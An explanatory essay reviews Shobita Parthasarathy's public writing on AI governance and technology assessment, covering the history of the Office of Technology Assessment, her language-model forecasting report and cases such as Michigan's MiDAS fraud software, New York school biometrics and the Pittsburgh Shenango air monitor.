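# Shobita Parthasarathy's public writing on AI governance, equity and technology assessment

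## Who Parthasarathy is and what technology assessment means

Shobita Parthasarathy is a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, where she directs the Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program at the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy. She writes and speaks to both scholars and general readers about who gains and who loses from new technology. Her early work was on genetic testing and patents, and since about 2022 a large share of her public work has been about AI. Much of what she asks governments to do is called technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society to guide public decisions about it. The United States once had a national agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

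### From gene patents to AI

Parthasarathy came to policy from biology. As an undergraduate at the University of Chicago during the Human Genome Project, she wondered what rules people would need to cope with the new genetic knowledge, as she recalled in the Ford School's *A program like no other* (2022). After college she worked for the National Academy of Sciences and for a White House committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments on people. She then did her graduate training at Cornell in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

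The spirometer, which measures lung capacity, is a good example of what people in STS look for. Its design rests on a false presumption that Black people have less lung capacity than others, as Parthasarathy (2026) wrote in *Parthasarathy proposes people-first technology regulation*. The error affects their medical care and their chances of compensation for an injury at work. An engineer who checked only the sensor would probably find nothing wrong, because the problem is an assumption about race, and some of the harm comes through a compensation system that the manufacturer does not run. This is why Parthasarathy called technologies "sociotechnical systems" in her first column for the journal Science, quoted in the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy's "Expert Voices" column in Science* (2025). Their proper working depends on human judgment, laws, social norms and other infrastructure.

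Michigan hired Parthasarathy in 2005 to help start a science policy program. A task force under James Duderstadt, a former president of the university, had recommended one senior and one junior appointment. The school never made the senior one, so she built the program herself as a first-year assistant professor. She ran it from 2006 to 2011, took over again in 2016, and was still its director in late 2026. By 2022, about 80 students, including future engineers, doctors and scientists, were taking its certificate alongside their main degrees. In 2021 the program won $400,000 from the Ford Foundation and $165,000 from the Sloan Foundation for research on large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language). It published a report on them the next year.

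Her two books come from the earlier period. *Building Genetic Medicine* (2007) is about the politics of genetic testing for breast cancer in different health systems. *Patent Politics* compares the United States and Europe. India Empire's *Shaping science, technology debates* summarizes its subject as the growing concern that patents no longer serve public health, economic equity, morality and democracy. Parthasarathy was interested in how patent decisions affect people who never appear before a patent office, such as patients who need a test that one company owns. Her questions about AI are much the same. She asks who took part in the decision to build a system and who has to live with the result.

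Parthasarathy's list of her writing and interviews, *Recent Work for Public Audiences*, starts with a 2011 piece on gene patents for Nature's website. Articles on the gene-editing technique CRISPR follow from 2016, including a 2018 proposal in Nature to use patents to regulate it. AI first appears in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, when the Los Angeles Times interviewed her about surveillance cameras in Beverly Hills and Nature interviewed her about language models. She then published essays on innovation and the public good in Boston Review (July 2023), on communities and AI in Issues in Science and Technology (May 2024), and in Science (January 2025) on Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which biologists debated the risks of genetic engineering. Science then gave her a two-year column. Its first three pieces covered the drive to scale technology up (September 2025), public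 trust in science (January 2026) and regulation (May 2026). She also hosts a podcast, The Received Wisdom, with Jack Stilgoe.

In 2022 she told the Ford School's magazine that AI "is not really that intelligent". That claim has aged badly, but her complaint did not depend on it. She was talking about algorithms that screen job applicants and inform bail and loan decisions, and about officials who assume that such tools are objective. A year after ChatGPT's release, she warned against treating AI as "an asteroid coming to destroy us all" or as a magic wand, McAlpine and Wadley reported in *Parthasarathy comments on one year of ChatGPT*. By September 2026, according to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy*, she was saying that the United States "urgently needs to regulate AI" because of present risks to privacy, civil liberties, equality, health and the environment.

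### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The National Academy of Sciences was already using the phrase "technology assessment" in a 1969 report to a House committee, quoted in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020). The academy wanted somebody to explore and weigh the likely consequences of a technological development, rather than have the country abandon technology or pursue it without control.

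Congress also wanted more power relative to the executive branch, which employed the scientists. Members of Congress felt they could only go along with what it proposed. In 1972 Charles Mosher, a Republican representative, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", as Will Rinehart recalls in *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019). The Technology Assessment Act passed that year, and the office opened in 1974. Its job under the law was to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

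A board of six senators and six representatives governed the OTA, with each group split evenly between the parties. Ten civilian experts advised the board, as Duffany (2025) notes in *Bring back the OTA*. Only the board, the office's director and the chairs of congressional committees could request studies, but they still requested many more than the staff could take on.

A study usually began with a committee's question. Once the board had approved it, the staff commissioned technical work from contractors and brought in advisers, outside reviewers and people with a stake in the outcome. At first the contractors more or less wrote the reports, but Peter Blair, a former assistant director, said in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that congressional staff could not easily absorb them. The permanent staff took over the writing, and the office's influence grew. An assessment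 took 18 months on average and ran to between 100 and 300 pages, with a one-page version that staff called a "Senator-sized summary". Assessments set out the options and the probable consequences of each, but after the first one the office stopped recommending any of them. At its peak the office had about 140 full-time employees and $22 million a year, and over its lifetime it produced some 750 reports.

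Blair's best example is electricity. In the 1980s, most utilities were telling Congress that the power system would collapse if the government opened it to competition. The office studied that claim and concluded that a careful transition was technically possible, and the industry later moved that way. The office's staff also helped committees after a report was finished. After an assessment on clean air, for example, committee members from both parties could ask the same staff to work out how a clause in a bill would affect a particular state.

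The office found it harder to work early, as the law required. Russell Peterson, the second director, drew up a list of priorities so that the office could study problems before Congress reached them. The committee chairs on the board thought this work would compete with their own requests for scarce staff, and Peterson lasted less than a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, put the committees' needs first while trying to keep some capacity for looking ahead. Anyone who wants a new office to catch AI systems before they spread has to address the same conflict, since committees tend to ask about a technology once their constituents are already complaining.

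### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut committee staff by a third. The new speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies to give his party the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. The Office of Technology Assessment took less than one percent of the legislative budget and had few protectors. At a hearing in April 1995, a witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that the office did "good work and useful work" but asked Congress to abolish it. The office's funding ended that November.

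The vote did not follow party lines neatly. Harry Reid, a Democrat, called the office a luxury. Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on its board, defended it with a list of savings, including $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration. An attempt to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that writes briefings for members, nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it.

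Between 1984 and 1988 the office had published three critical reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and Republicans resented them. Granger Morgan, who once worked there, told Duffany that this resentment contributed to the office's closing. Graves and Schuman agree, but think the symbolic value of closing an agency mattered far more. Blair mainly blames the office's lack of allies. It served committee chairs, but in 1995 the chairs changed, and about a third of the members were new and had no idea what it did. Rinehart blames its neutrality, because an office that never took sides had few enemies but also nobody with a stake in its survival. These accounts are compatible, and none gives poor work as the main cause.

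### What Congress has now

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so reviving the office would in principle take only an appropriation. Much of its work has gone to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO began with a $500,000 pilot in 2002, whose first study was about biometric checks at the border. The pilot became permanent, and in January 2019 the GAO set up a full unit, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff. By mid-2026 it had more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The unit had published close to 40 technology assessments by September 2025, along with two-page explainers, including one on AI agents. Unlike the old office, it also does other work. Technology assessment took a little less than half of its resources in its first year, and the rest went to audits and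 related work.

It is also less secure than those figures suggest. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by 49 percent. The agency's head, Gene Dodaro, wrote to the House that losing 63 percent of its staff would force it to cut back its investment in science and technology, among other things.

Attempts to bring back the OTA have lost support in Congress. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a House bill in 2019 to rename and modernize it, and 51 members cosponsored it, one of them a Republican. The next Congress's version had 31 cosponsors and the one after that had 11, all Democrats. Thom Tillis, a Republican, sponsored companion bills in the Senate in the first and third of those Congresses, but his staff said in 2025 that he would not do so again. The House approved $6 million for the office in its 2020 spending bill, but the Senate removed it. In May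 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount. Takano's office was still promising a new bill late that year, and by mid-2026 rebuilding the OTA was still listed as one of the things Congress could do.

### The argument over bringing it back

Critics of the old office called it slow, partisan or redundant. They have a point about speed, as Blair concedes, adding that the National Academies were if anything slower. A new office could mix short papers with long studies, as the GAO already does. Germany, which kept its equivalent of the OTA, is an encouraging example because its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch.

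The charge of partisanship is harder to settle. Gingrich described the office as a bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats. Blair replies that the missile-defense work addressed a technical question, whether the system would function, and that the evidence at the time indicated it would not. The office's evenly divided board and Grassley's support also count in its favor. But Rinehart was concerned about a future office. He argued in 2019 that a revival needs both parties, and that one backed only by Democrats would be seen as theirs from the first day and would probably not survive the next round of cuts. The sponsor numbers since then have made his concern look stronger.

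Another objection to the OTA is that it is redundant. Gingrich said that members could get advice directly from scientists. The GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says that the agency's own unit can now meet "almost any congressional S&T need". Rinehart would rather expand that unit and spend on congressional staff, with a revived OTA as a last resort. But outside evaluators of the GAO's 2002 pilot, though they praised its first report, warned that an audit agency has the wrong culture for the job. Blair says that the GAO's version still lacks the peer review and outside expertise that made the OTA's studies good. He answers Gingrich that Congress has plenty of advice but no way of judging it, and he once told a congressman that it needs the equivalent of a house inspector.

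Supporters now also point to AI, where they argue that industry fills the gap. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million together, and that company briefings take the place of independent knowledge. These sums cover everything the firms lobby about, so they only loosely measure how much Congress depends on them for advice about AI. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, offers more telling evidence. He says congressional aides come to him saying that their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction.

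Even so, a new office would not repair Congress by itself. Between 1994 and 1996, House committee staff, who used to read the reports, fell from 1,947 to 1,306. Zach Graves now estimates that an equivalent office would cost close to $100 million a year, about twice the old budget after inflation. He and Schuman proposed that the GAO unit study federal programs and a small separate service watch emerging technologies.

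Supporters also disagree about what the office should do. Brookings' *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment* argues that it should recommend policies on AI bias, jobs, safety and inequality, although the old office won its bipartisan reputation by refraining from recommending policies. Graves and Schuman want it to address ethics and borrow methods of public participation from other countries. Parthasarathy's position is closer to theirs and perhaps goes further. She wants governments to count historians of technology, ordinary citizens and representatives of marginalized communities (groups with little economic or political power) among the experts who assess technology.

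## Assessing technology before it is used: language models, school cameras and Michigan's fraud software

Parthasarathy shares the old Office of Technology Assessment's aim, but her main proposals on AI do not ask Congress to revive it. *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky et al., 2022), the Michigan program's report on language models, which she wrote with six co-authors, makes 12 policy recommendations, and none mentions the office. It recommends that a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission approve language models, test their training text periodically and publish users' complaints. The recommendation closest to a national assessment body is for a standards organization to publish yearly evaluations of the models, covering accuracy, data security and bias, among other things, but not dangerous capabilities.

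Parthasarathy wants assessors whose findings can keep a product off the market. The OTA could only advise Congress, and her 2024 essay on impact assessment and her 2026 column on regulation do not call for its return either.

### Predicting the effects of language models

The Michigan program calls its forecasting method the analogical case study. The method builds on a finding in science and technology studies that societies tend to respond to new technologies in recurring ways. If they do, the history of an older technology can indicate who will gain from a newer one, who will suffer and who will resist it.

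The language model team began work in May 2021. Its members read the small existing literature, and some speculative fiction for ideas. Then they looked for two types of precedent. Some resembled language models in that they processed large amounts of data, often to make predictions. Others had effects that people already expected from language models, such as racial bias or heavy energy use. The cases included biobanks, the spirometer and traffic lights, which took over a job from police officers. After each round, the team discussed what it had learned and identified more cases. It stopped after dozens of cases, when it was confident that it had found all the implications it could anticipate.

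The team predicted six broad effects. The first three come from building the models and the others from using them.

| Predicted effect | One of the team's precedents |
|---|---|
| Worse environmental injustice | Highway planners displaced Black and immigrant families |
| A growing thirst for data | Genetic tests reveal facts about relatives who never consented |
| Quick integration into existing systems | Carmakers won over skeptical farmers by promoting the car as a power source |
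| More inequality | The spirometer has a false assumption about race built in |
| Changes in work and expertise | Genetic counselors kept the harder, more stressful cases when companies began selling tests directly |
| More social fragmentation | Plagiarism detectors set off an arms race with services that help students cheat |

Language models run in data centers, and the team expected companies to need many more of these and to look for the cheapest land. It compared this expansion to highway building in the mid-20th century, when city planners used federal highway money to clear what they called blight. The planners mostly chose Black and immigrant neighborhoods that had already gone through decades of disinvestment, and the new roads mainly served white suburban commuters. Highway building displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s. The team concluded that data centers,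 too, would displace people with little money or power.

The team used other histories to predict what would happen to the people who stayed. Communities near refineries and power plants had long put up with pollution. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft and Yahoo were already using more than four times as much electricity as all the homes and small businesses there. The team also thought that protest would become harder, because the government would class data centers as critical infrastructure. More than a dozen states had passed critical infrastructure laws to criminalize protests against pipelines. In 2018, officers in Louisiana arrested three people who were observing pipeline construction from a canoe and a kayak, though prosecutors later dropped the charges.

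At least one of the supporting figures is less alarming than it looks. The team compares the 360,000 gallons of water a medium-sized data center needs each day with the 5 billion gallons the city of Ann Arbor uses each year. Over a full year, the data center would use about 2.6 percent as much water as the city.

Okerlund and colleagues noted that people near some data centers were already worried in 2022. During a severe drought in The Dalles, Oregon, Google cited trade secrets and refused to disclose how much water its planned data centers would use. Residents of Quincy feared power shortages and higher prices, and there were concerns about toxic fumes from Microsoft's 24 backup diesel generators. The team thought such concerns were unlikely to influence where companies build.

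Worries like these do not show that marginalized communities will bear most of the harm, which is the team's central claim. Parthasarathy wrote in May 2026 that communities of color have become "lucrative sites for data centers", but she gave no figures. The comparison with highways is also weakest on this point. Highway planners could force people out of their homes, while a company that buys empty rural land may displace nobody, even if it raises the neighbors' bills.

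The team was wrong about translation. It thought language models were unlikely to translate well, even into and out of English and Chinese, and that scientists elsewhere would try them and give up. Two years later, in an essay for Issues in Science and Technology (2024), Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman, a doctoral student at Michigan, praised real-time translation for languages like English as "a major technological breakthrough". The method missed a capability that arrived almost at once, which isn't very surprising. The history of highways or spirometers can suggest whom a new technology will harm, but it has little to do with how good the technology will become.

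The method is probably also biased toward predicting harm. Researchers who pick a precedent because it had a feared effect will find that effect in it. The team described no step for finding technologies that raised the same fears but proved harmless. The team did predict some benefits, such as more privacy for disabled and elderly people who now depend on human assistants.

### Facial recognition in New York schools

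In 2020, the program had applied the same method to facial recognition in schools. Parthasarathy and Katzman cite New York's handling of that technology as an example of an assessment that worked. By their account, the state's Office of Information Technology Services studied the technology and found that even accurate systems would violate civil rights. The legislature then banned it in schools.

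The Lockport district in western New York switched on a $1.4 million biometric system in January 2020, TIME reported, and the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the state's education department on behalf of two parents. That same year, before any state report existed, the legislature passed a law that stopped schools from using almost any biometric technology until at least July 2022. Under the law, published by the New York State Senate as *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, the education commissioner could not lift the moratorium until the technology office had held public hearings and reported on a long list of questions, including whether error rates differed by race.

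The office issued its report on August 7, 2023, after the legislature had already acted. On September 27 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, issued an order that banned facial recognition and let schools make their own decisions about fingerprints and other biometrics (New York State Education Department, 2023).

The report's published wording is also more guarded than Parthasarathy and Katzman suggest. TIME quotes it as acknowledging that the risks "may outweigh the benefits". Foss (2023), in *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*, adds that safety concerns "could legitimize" the use of facial recognition on visitors. One of Rosa's reasons was that there was little information about real situations in which the technology had helped prevent violence.

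The Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) presented her order as the end of a ban because it allowed schools to use the other biometrics. Jake Parker, who handles government relations for the association, told Foss that the state had relied on outdated research and that unequal error rates were "mostly a solved problem".

Even if Parker is right, better accuracy would not have fixed Lockport's plan. The state's report cited research that 70 percent of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students. But Lockport had agreed not to put any students in its database, so even a perfectly accurate system would not have flagged a current student. Assessors could find this problem only by asking how the school would use the cameras, the sort of question Parthasarathy wants them to ask. The New York case supports her on this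 point, despite her mistake about the sequence.

### MiDAS and "sacrifice subjects"

Parthasarathy uses MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, as an example of what happens without such a review. The state's unemployment agency, under pressure to find money, launched the system in October 2013. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), a case summary from Parthasarathy's own program.

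A federal appeals court described how the system worked in an opinion available on FindLaw. The agency programmed the software with logic trees, which are fixed rules about what follows from each answer. When the software flagged a claim, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. The person then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

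Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) summarizes the case at an earlier stage, when the courts were still working from the plaintiffs' allegations. According to those allegations, no human took part in the decision, and MiDAS found fraud whenever people reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned some. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March could therefore be found to have committed fraud.

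In her column, Parthasarathy wrote that fraud detection rose fivefold and that the state garnished wages and took very high penalties from the 40,000 people the system flagged. After nine years, she wrote, a group of them received a $20 million settlement along with $20.5 million from the legislature, a "paltry sum" for each person.

Her outline is right, but several of the details are doubtful:

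- **The fivefold rise.** She gives no source for it, and a rise in accusations is not a rise in detected fraud if many of the accusations are false. Carr puts the error rate at 93 percent, citing a newspaper. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* refers to that figure as an "alleged" one.
- **The 40,000 people.** The agency says that errors led it to accuse about this many people wrongly. But only some of them had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, Michigan Public (2023) reported, citing the court's order.
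- **The "paltry sum".** The state's supreme court limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. The average works out at roughly $6,200 before any legal fees. Their lawyer said in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* that all of them would get back more than they had lost. The settlement left out most of the 40,000, although Carr notes that the state had separately reimbursed people for lost benefits.
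- **The $20.5 million.** The legislature did appropriate $20 million in 2022, but for the settlement itself, as MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) shows. Parthasarathy may have counted the same money twice, or she may mean the earlier reimbursements.

The claimants waited more than eight years for final approval of their settlement. They sued in 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023), and the court gave its approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). By then, some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. A separate federal case supports Parthasarathy's view that courts are at best a partial solution. In 2023 the appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like theirs were unlawful, and it did not decide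 whether they were.

Parthasarathy calls MiDAS "AI–enabled". That description is loose if AI means software that learns from data, because the court describes rules that the agency itself had programmed. Her argument doesn't depend on the label, though, because the fault was a policy of treating people who didn't respond as guilty. A law that applied only to machine learning would not have covered it.

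She also says that regulation with "holistic risk evaluation" could have avoided all of this. An outside reviewer could probably have found the fault without predicting anything, by comparing the software's logic trees with the federal rules. In September 2015, a US Labor Department official told the agency that every finding of fraud required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the charge, and that an automated system could not make such a finding.

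But Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". As a defendant, he had a reason to say this, and the court could not tell which director he had warned. He also drafted the agency's later reply to the Labor Department defending the automated findings. If his testimony is true, another advisory report might have gone unheeded too.

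The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state's own audit came out in February 2016, and the agency generally agreed with it, FOX 17 (2016) reported. A review before October 2013, by someone with the power to stop the launch, might have helped.

Parthasarathy calls the victims of MiDAS "sacrifice subjects". She adapted the term from "sacrifice zones", the writer Steve Lerner's name for the areas around heavy industry and military bases, where residents suffer for the sake of production or national security. Sacrifice subjects need not live near one another, but innovation systematically harms them all, usually without their consent or compensation, and the harms accumulate.

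Parthasarathy's account of disabled people is a better example than MiDAS, which was a single system and many of whose victims eventually got money. Disabled people may come to depend on a device whose maker goes out of business or stops supporting it, and they may face discriminatory hiring software when they look for work. A regulator who checks each product separately could find each risk tolerable without considering their combined effect.

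### Review before sale

Parthasarathy and Katzman propose an impact assessment before an AI system reaches the market. They took the idea from the 1970 law that requires environmental reviews of development projects. Assessors would first audit the data and algorithms for results that might harm marginalized communities. Then they would look at where the system will operate and who will use it, because even a tool that works well can worsen inequality. Social scientists, lawyers and humanists would take part, along with paid volunteers from the affected communities.

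The environmental law requires federal agencies to study the damage before they decide, but it doesn't forbid them to go ahead. Parthasarathy and Katzman would prohibit technologies that disproportionately harm marginalized communities. They don't say how large the disparity would have to be, which seems like a serious gap because many technologies harm some groups more than others.

One drawback of this approach is delay. For almost three years, New York's schools could not use fingerprint readers for things like lunch payments, though Rosa eventually decided that such uses raised little concern. Language models would be even harder to assess before they are used, because the Michigan team took about 11 months to produce its report and developers now release new models faster than that.

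Parthasarathy replies that weak regulation also does harm, because it reduces public trust in technology. The 2022 recommendations offer a more practical answer, which is to scrutinize most closely the apps with the most serious consequences, such as those in criminal justice and patient care. Regulators could also focus on how technology is used, since a rule about whether software may convict someone of fraud by default does not go out of date with each new model.

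Reviewing specific uses would also make prediction easier. The Michigan team misjudged translation because it had to guess what a general-purpose technology would become. Assessors of MiDAS or Lockport's cameras would have had a finished plan to review.

A harder objection to answer is that there is little evidence such assessments improve people's lives. New York's review led to a clear decision, but that doesn't show that students benefited. Parthasarathy's other model is ANSES, the French agency that assesses risks from food, the environment and work. She discloses in her column that she sits on its Scientific Council, so her description is an insider's.

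She writes that ANSES used to rely on purely technical evaluations by outside specialists. In 2022 it set up a department of sociologists, economists and other social scientists, who review research and interview the people affected. In 2023 it published an opinion on new genomic technologies, in which it encouraged attention to their broad social and political implications. It has also invited farmers to discuss bird flu, because the usual response of killing whole flocks can ruin farmers.

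Parthasarathy says the French government and private actors have used the genomics opinion in policy discussions, and she admits the venture is new. None of her French examples is about AI, and she does not yet give a case where the social scientists' work changed a decision about a product.

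## Who decides what gets built: the Pittsburgh air monitor, One Laptop per Child and the push for scale

An impact assessment begins after somebody has decided what to build, but Parthasarathy thinks that decision causes much of the harm. She argues that governments and companies fund work on problems that promise a profitable product, and that experts choose among those problems with little input from anyone else. Marginalized communities then get fewer of the benefits and more of the harms.

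### Her critique of innovation policy

Parthasarathy made this argument to Congress in February 2021, in *Testimony Before the United States House Subcommittee on Energy and Water Development*. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on energy, she said, often because their homes are badly insulated. Yet even efficient light bulbs cost more and are harder to find in high-poverty areas. Government research programs favor projects that look technically feasible and economically viable. When inequities appear later, officials turn to subsidies, retraining and campaigns to convince people of the technology's benefits, but she said these often have limited success.

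Parthasarathy wanted the Department of Energy to involve social scientists and people from affected communities in its funding decisions from the start. Her precedent came from breast cancer research. In the 1990s, women with the disease joined the panels that reviewed grant proposals for a Defense Department research program. In one project, women persuaded researchers to study pollutants by zip code instead of by county. This is good evidence that patients can improve technical decisions, but weaker evidence about poor neighborhoods, because breast cancer patients already had a national coalition that could lobby Congress.

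She extended the argument to medicine in a 2022 essay that the Ford School reprinted as *Innovation as a force for equity* (2026). Since 1980, universities have been able to patent what their employees discover with federal money. The government kept the right to license an invention to other companies if the owner didn't adequately commercialize it. When she wrote, no agency had ever used that right. The Defense Department declined to use it for Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug it had helped pay to develop, which cost more than $129,000 a year per American patient.

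Besides price, she objects that the system neglects solutions nobody can sell. Asthma is strongly associated with poverty, and its triggers include air pollution and dust. But research has focused mainly on genes and biological mechanisms, which can lead to a drug that a company can patent, unlike cleaner air. She proposed that funding agencies require an equity assessment with each grant application and open offices to support grassroots inventors, as India has done since 2000. She would also have the government suspend patents in some cases.

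In *Can Innovation Serve the Public Good?* (Boston Review, July 2023), Parthasarathy criticized the whole sequence from idea to market. She suggested that citizens and experts from several fields review a design as soon as the patent application becomes public. Her main example was the pulse oximeter, a fingertip device that estimates blood oxygen and can read too high in Black patients.

Her two accounts of the oximeter differ. In 2022 she wrote that the problem became clear only during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 she wrote that physicians had published doubts in the 1990s and 2000s, and that the manufacturers mostly did not respond. The later account better supports her argument about power, since it implies that information alone was not enough. But it also makes her remedy look weak, because she hoped an early review would lead to more studies and perhaps a caution to users, and the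 companies had already ignored several studies.

Parthasarathy grants that the usual approach has produced economic growth, jobs and many valuable products. I would be wary of applying her critique to all research. People know which problems they live with, but basic science often proves useful in ways that neither they nor the scientists could have asked for at the start.

### Four kinds of remedy for unfair AI

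Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman apply the same argument to AI in their book chapter *Bringing Power In*. They sort the usual remedies into four kinds and argue that each falls short if the same people stay in charge.

| Remedy | One of their examples | Why it falls short, in their view | What they want instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | To improve facial recognition, a Google contractor paid homeless Black men a few dollars each and photographed them without informed consent | Police can misuse an accurate system too | Engineers start from problems that residents name |
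| Organizational | Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI group, lost their jobs after a dispute over a paper on language models | Ethics teams lack authority and money | Equity teams that report to the chief executive, with secure funding |
| Legal | New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software | The law defines the audits poorly, and companies can look for lenient auditors | Reviews that cover social effects as well as accuracy |
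| Civic | Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute holds public dialogues on biometric technology | Such groups are separate from the people who make decisions | Public deliberation with a direct link to decisions |

Independent evidence supports them on the New York City law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the required audits and found them at only 18. Some of the others may not have broken the law, because it leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether it covers their software, which is itself a serious weakness.

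Their own program's work in Detroit shows how hard it is to influence decisions about technology through civic action. The program wrote a brief on sensors that detect gunshots, and a local group, We the People Michigan, used it to challenge the city's spending on the sensors. The city council still voted in October 2022 to expand the system.

The chapter is better at explaining why the usual remedies disappoint than at showing that a shift in power works. Its evidence for such a shift comes mainly from a few cases, the most detailed of which is in Pittsburgh.

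### The Pittsburgh air monitor

The Shenango plant, on Neville Island in the Ohio River near Pittsburgh, made coke, a fuel for steelmaking. According to *Community-Empowered Air Quality Monitoring System* (Hsu, Dille and colleagues, 2018), about 70,000 people lived close enough to suffer from its pollution. Residents reported breathing problems and kept their windows closed at night because of the smell. They had formed a group, Allegheny County Clean Air Now, and were already petitioning regulators. But the plant leaked smoke irregularly, and residents found it hard to report exactly when a leak had happened and how it had affected their air.

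The Carnegie Mellon University researchers began by going to the group's monthly meetings. In January 2015 they installed a camera in a volunteer's home and pointed it at the plant. It took a picture every five seconds, or about 17,000 a day, and residents could search the resulting video on a website. Residents found that still screenshots from this first version didn't show how the smoke moved or how long it lasted, and that pictures of smoke didn't show what was happening to the air in their neighborhoods.

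So the team added a tool for making short animated images, along with particle readings from the health department's station and a form on which residents rated bad smells from 1 to 5. But searching the video by hand took far too long, and the official station reported only once an hour. The finished system therefore included six sensors in the community and software that detected smoke in the video automatically.

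With all this on one screen, a resident could match a leak on video with the wind direction, particle readings and neighbors' complaints at that moment. That is good evidence of when smoke escaped and where it probably went, but it doesn't by itself prove that a leak broke the law or made anyone ill. Hsu and colleagues openly sided with the residents and wanted the system to help them challenge the company and the regulators, who had more power.

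They evaluated whether people shared the images and whether using the system made residents more aware of the pollution and more confident that they could do something about it. This is a different question from whether the monitor reduced pollution. The image-sharing records run from August 2015 to July 2016, but the plant stopped production in January 2016, about halfway through.

Parthasarathy and Katzman go further in Issues in Science and Technology, writing that after the residents submitted their data, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed to review the plant's compliance, and within a year the parent company announced that the plant would close. Readers would naturally assume that the monitor caused the closure, though Parthasarathy and Katzman do not quite say so. Neither the essay nor the chapter mentions the steel market.

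The Shenango coke plant's owner, DTE Energy Services (2015), announced on December 17 that it was closing the plant "in response to a sharp downturn in the North American steel industry". The company's record of pollution fines gave it a reason to blame the market, so its statement alone is weak evidence, but other reporting supports it. Aupperlee reported in *DTE will shut down Shenango coke plant near Pittsburgh in mid-January* that the plant's main customer, AK Steel, was shutting down a blast furnace in Kentucky that burned Shenango's coke. In WESA's *Shenango Coke Plant Closing*, the reporter who broke the story said that the plant had gone from six buyers in 2012 to two in 2015 and then to none.

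The federal government also looked into the job losses, because workers hurt by foreign trade can get special assistance. It turned the Shenango workers down in May 2016. Their union appealed, and the Department of Labor's *Notice of Revised Determination on Reconsideration* (2017) reversed the decision, finding that losing business with a customer had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. That finding doesn't rule out other causes, but it didn't depend on the company's press release.

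Pollution control could have been one of those causes. DTE had spent $22 million on improvements to the old plant since buying it in 2008, according to TribLIVE's *Shenango Inc. begins shutdown of Neville Island coke plant*. A month before the announcement, it was promising another $41 million. Strict regulation makes an old plant more expensive to run, and the residents' data may have made regulators stricter. But regulators had been pressing the plant long before the camera went up. Shenango Inc. (2012) described a settlement with the EPA and state and county agencies over violations alleged in 2006. The $41 million promise also suggests that DTE still meant to keep the plant running that autumn, when the residents already had their monitor.

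The plant lost its last customers, which is enough to explain why it closed. The monitor's smaller contribution was helping residents get the EPA's attention after years of trying.

The closure seems to have improved the neighbors' health. Wuyue Yu and George Thurston of New York University found in 2023 that weekly emergency visits for heart problems among nearby residents fell by about 42 percent immediately afterward.

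### One Laptop per Child

Parthasarathy and Katzman use One Laptop per Child as the opposite case. The MIT Media Lab developed the project and international donors funded it, hoping that cheap connected laptops would improve the education of poor children around the world. They say it failed because the laptops were hard for children to use, broke often and relied on electricity that was intermittent at best. The built-in content also did little for local educational goals.

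They cite no trial, but Peru ran a large one. It assigned laptops to rural primary schools at random, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the program. Julián Cristia, Pablo Ibarrarán and colleagues reported the results from 319 schools after 15 months in *Technology and Child Development* (2012). The program raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used computers much more at school and at home. Their math and language scores didn't improve, but they did somewhat better on tests of general cognitive skills, such as finding the missing piece of a visual pattern.

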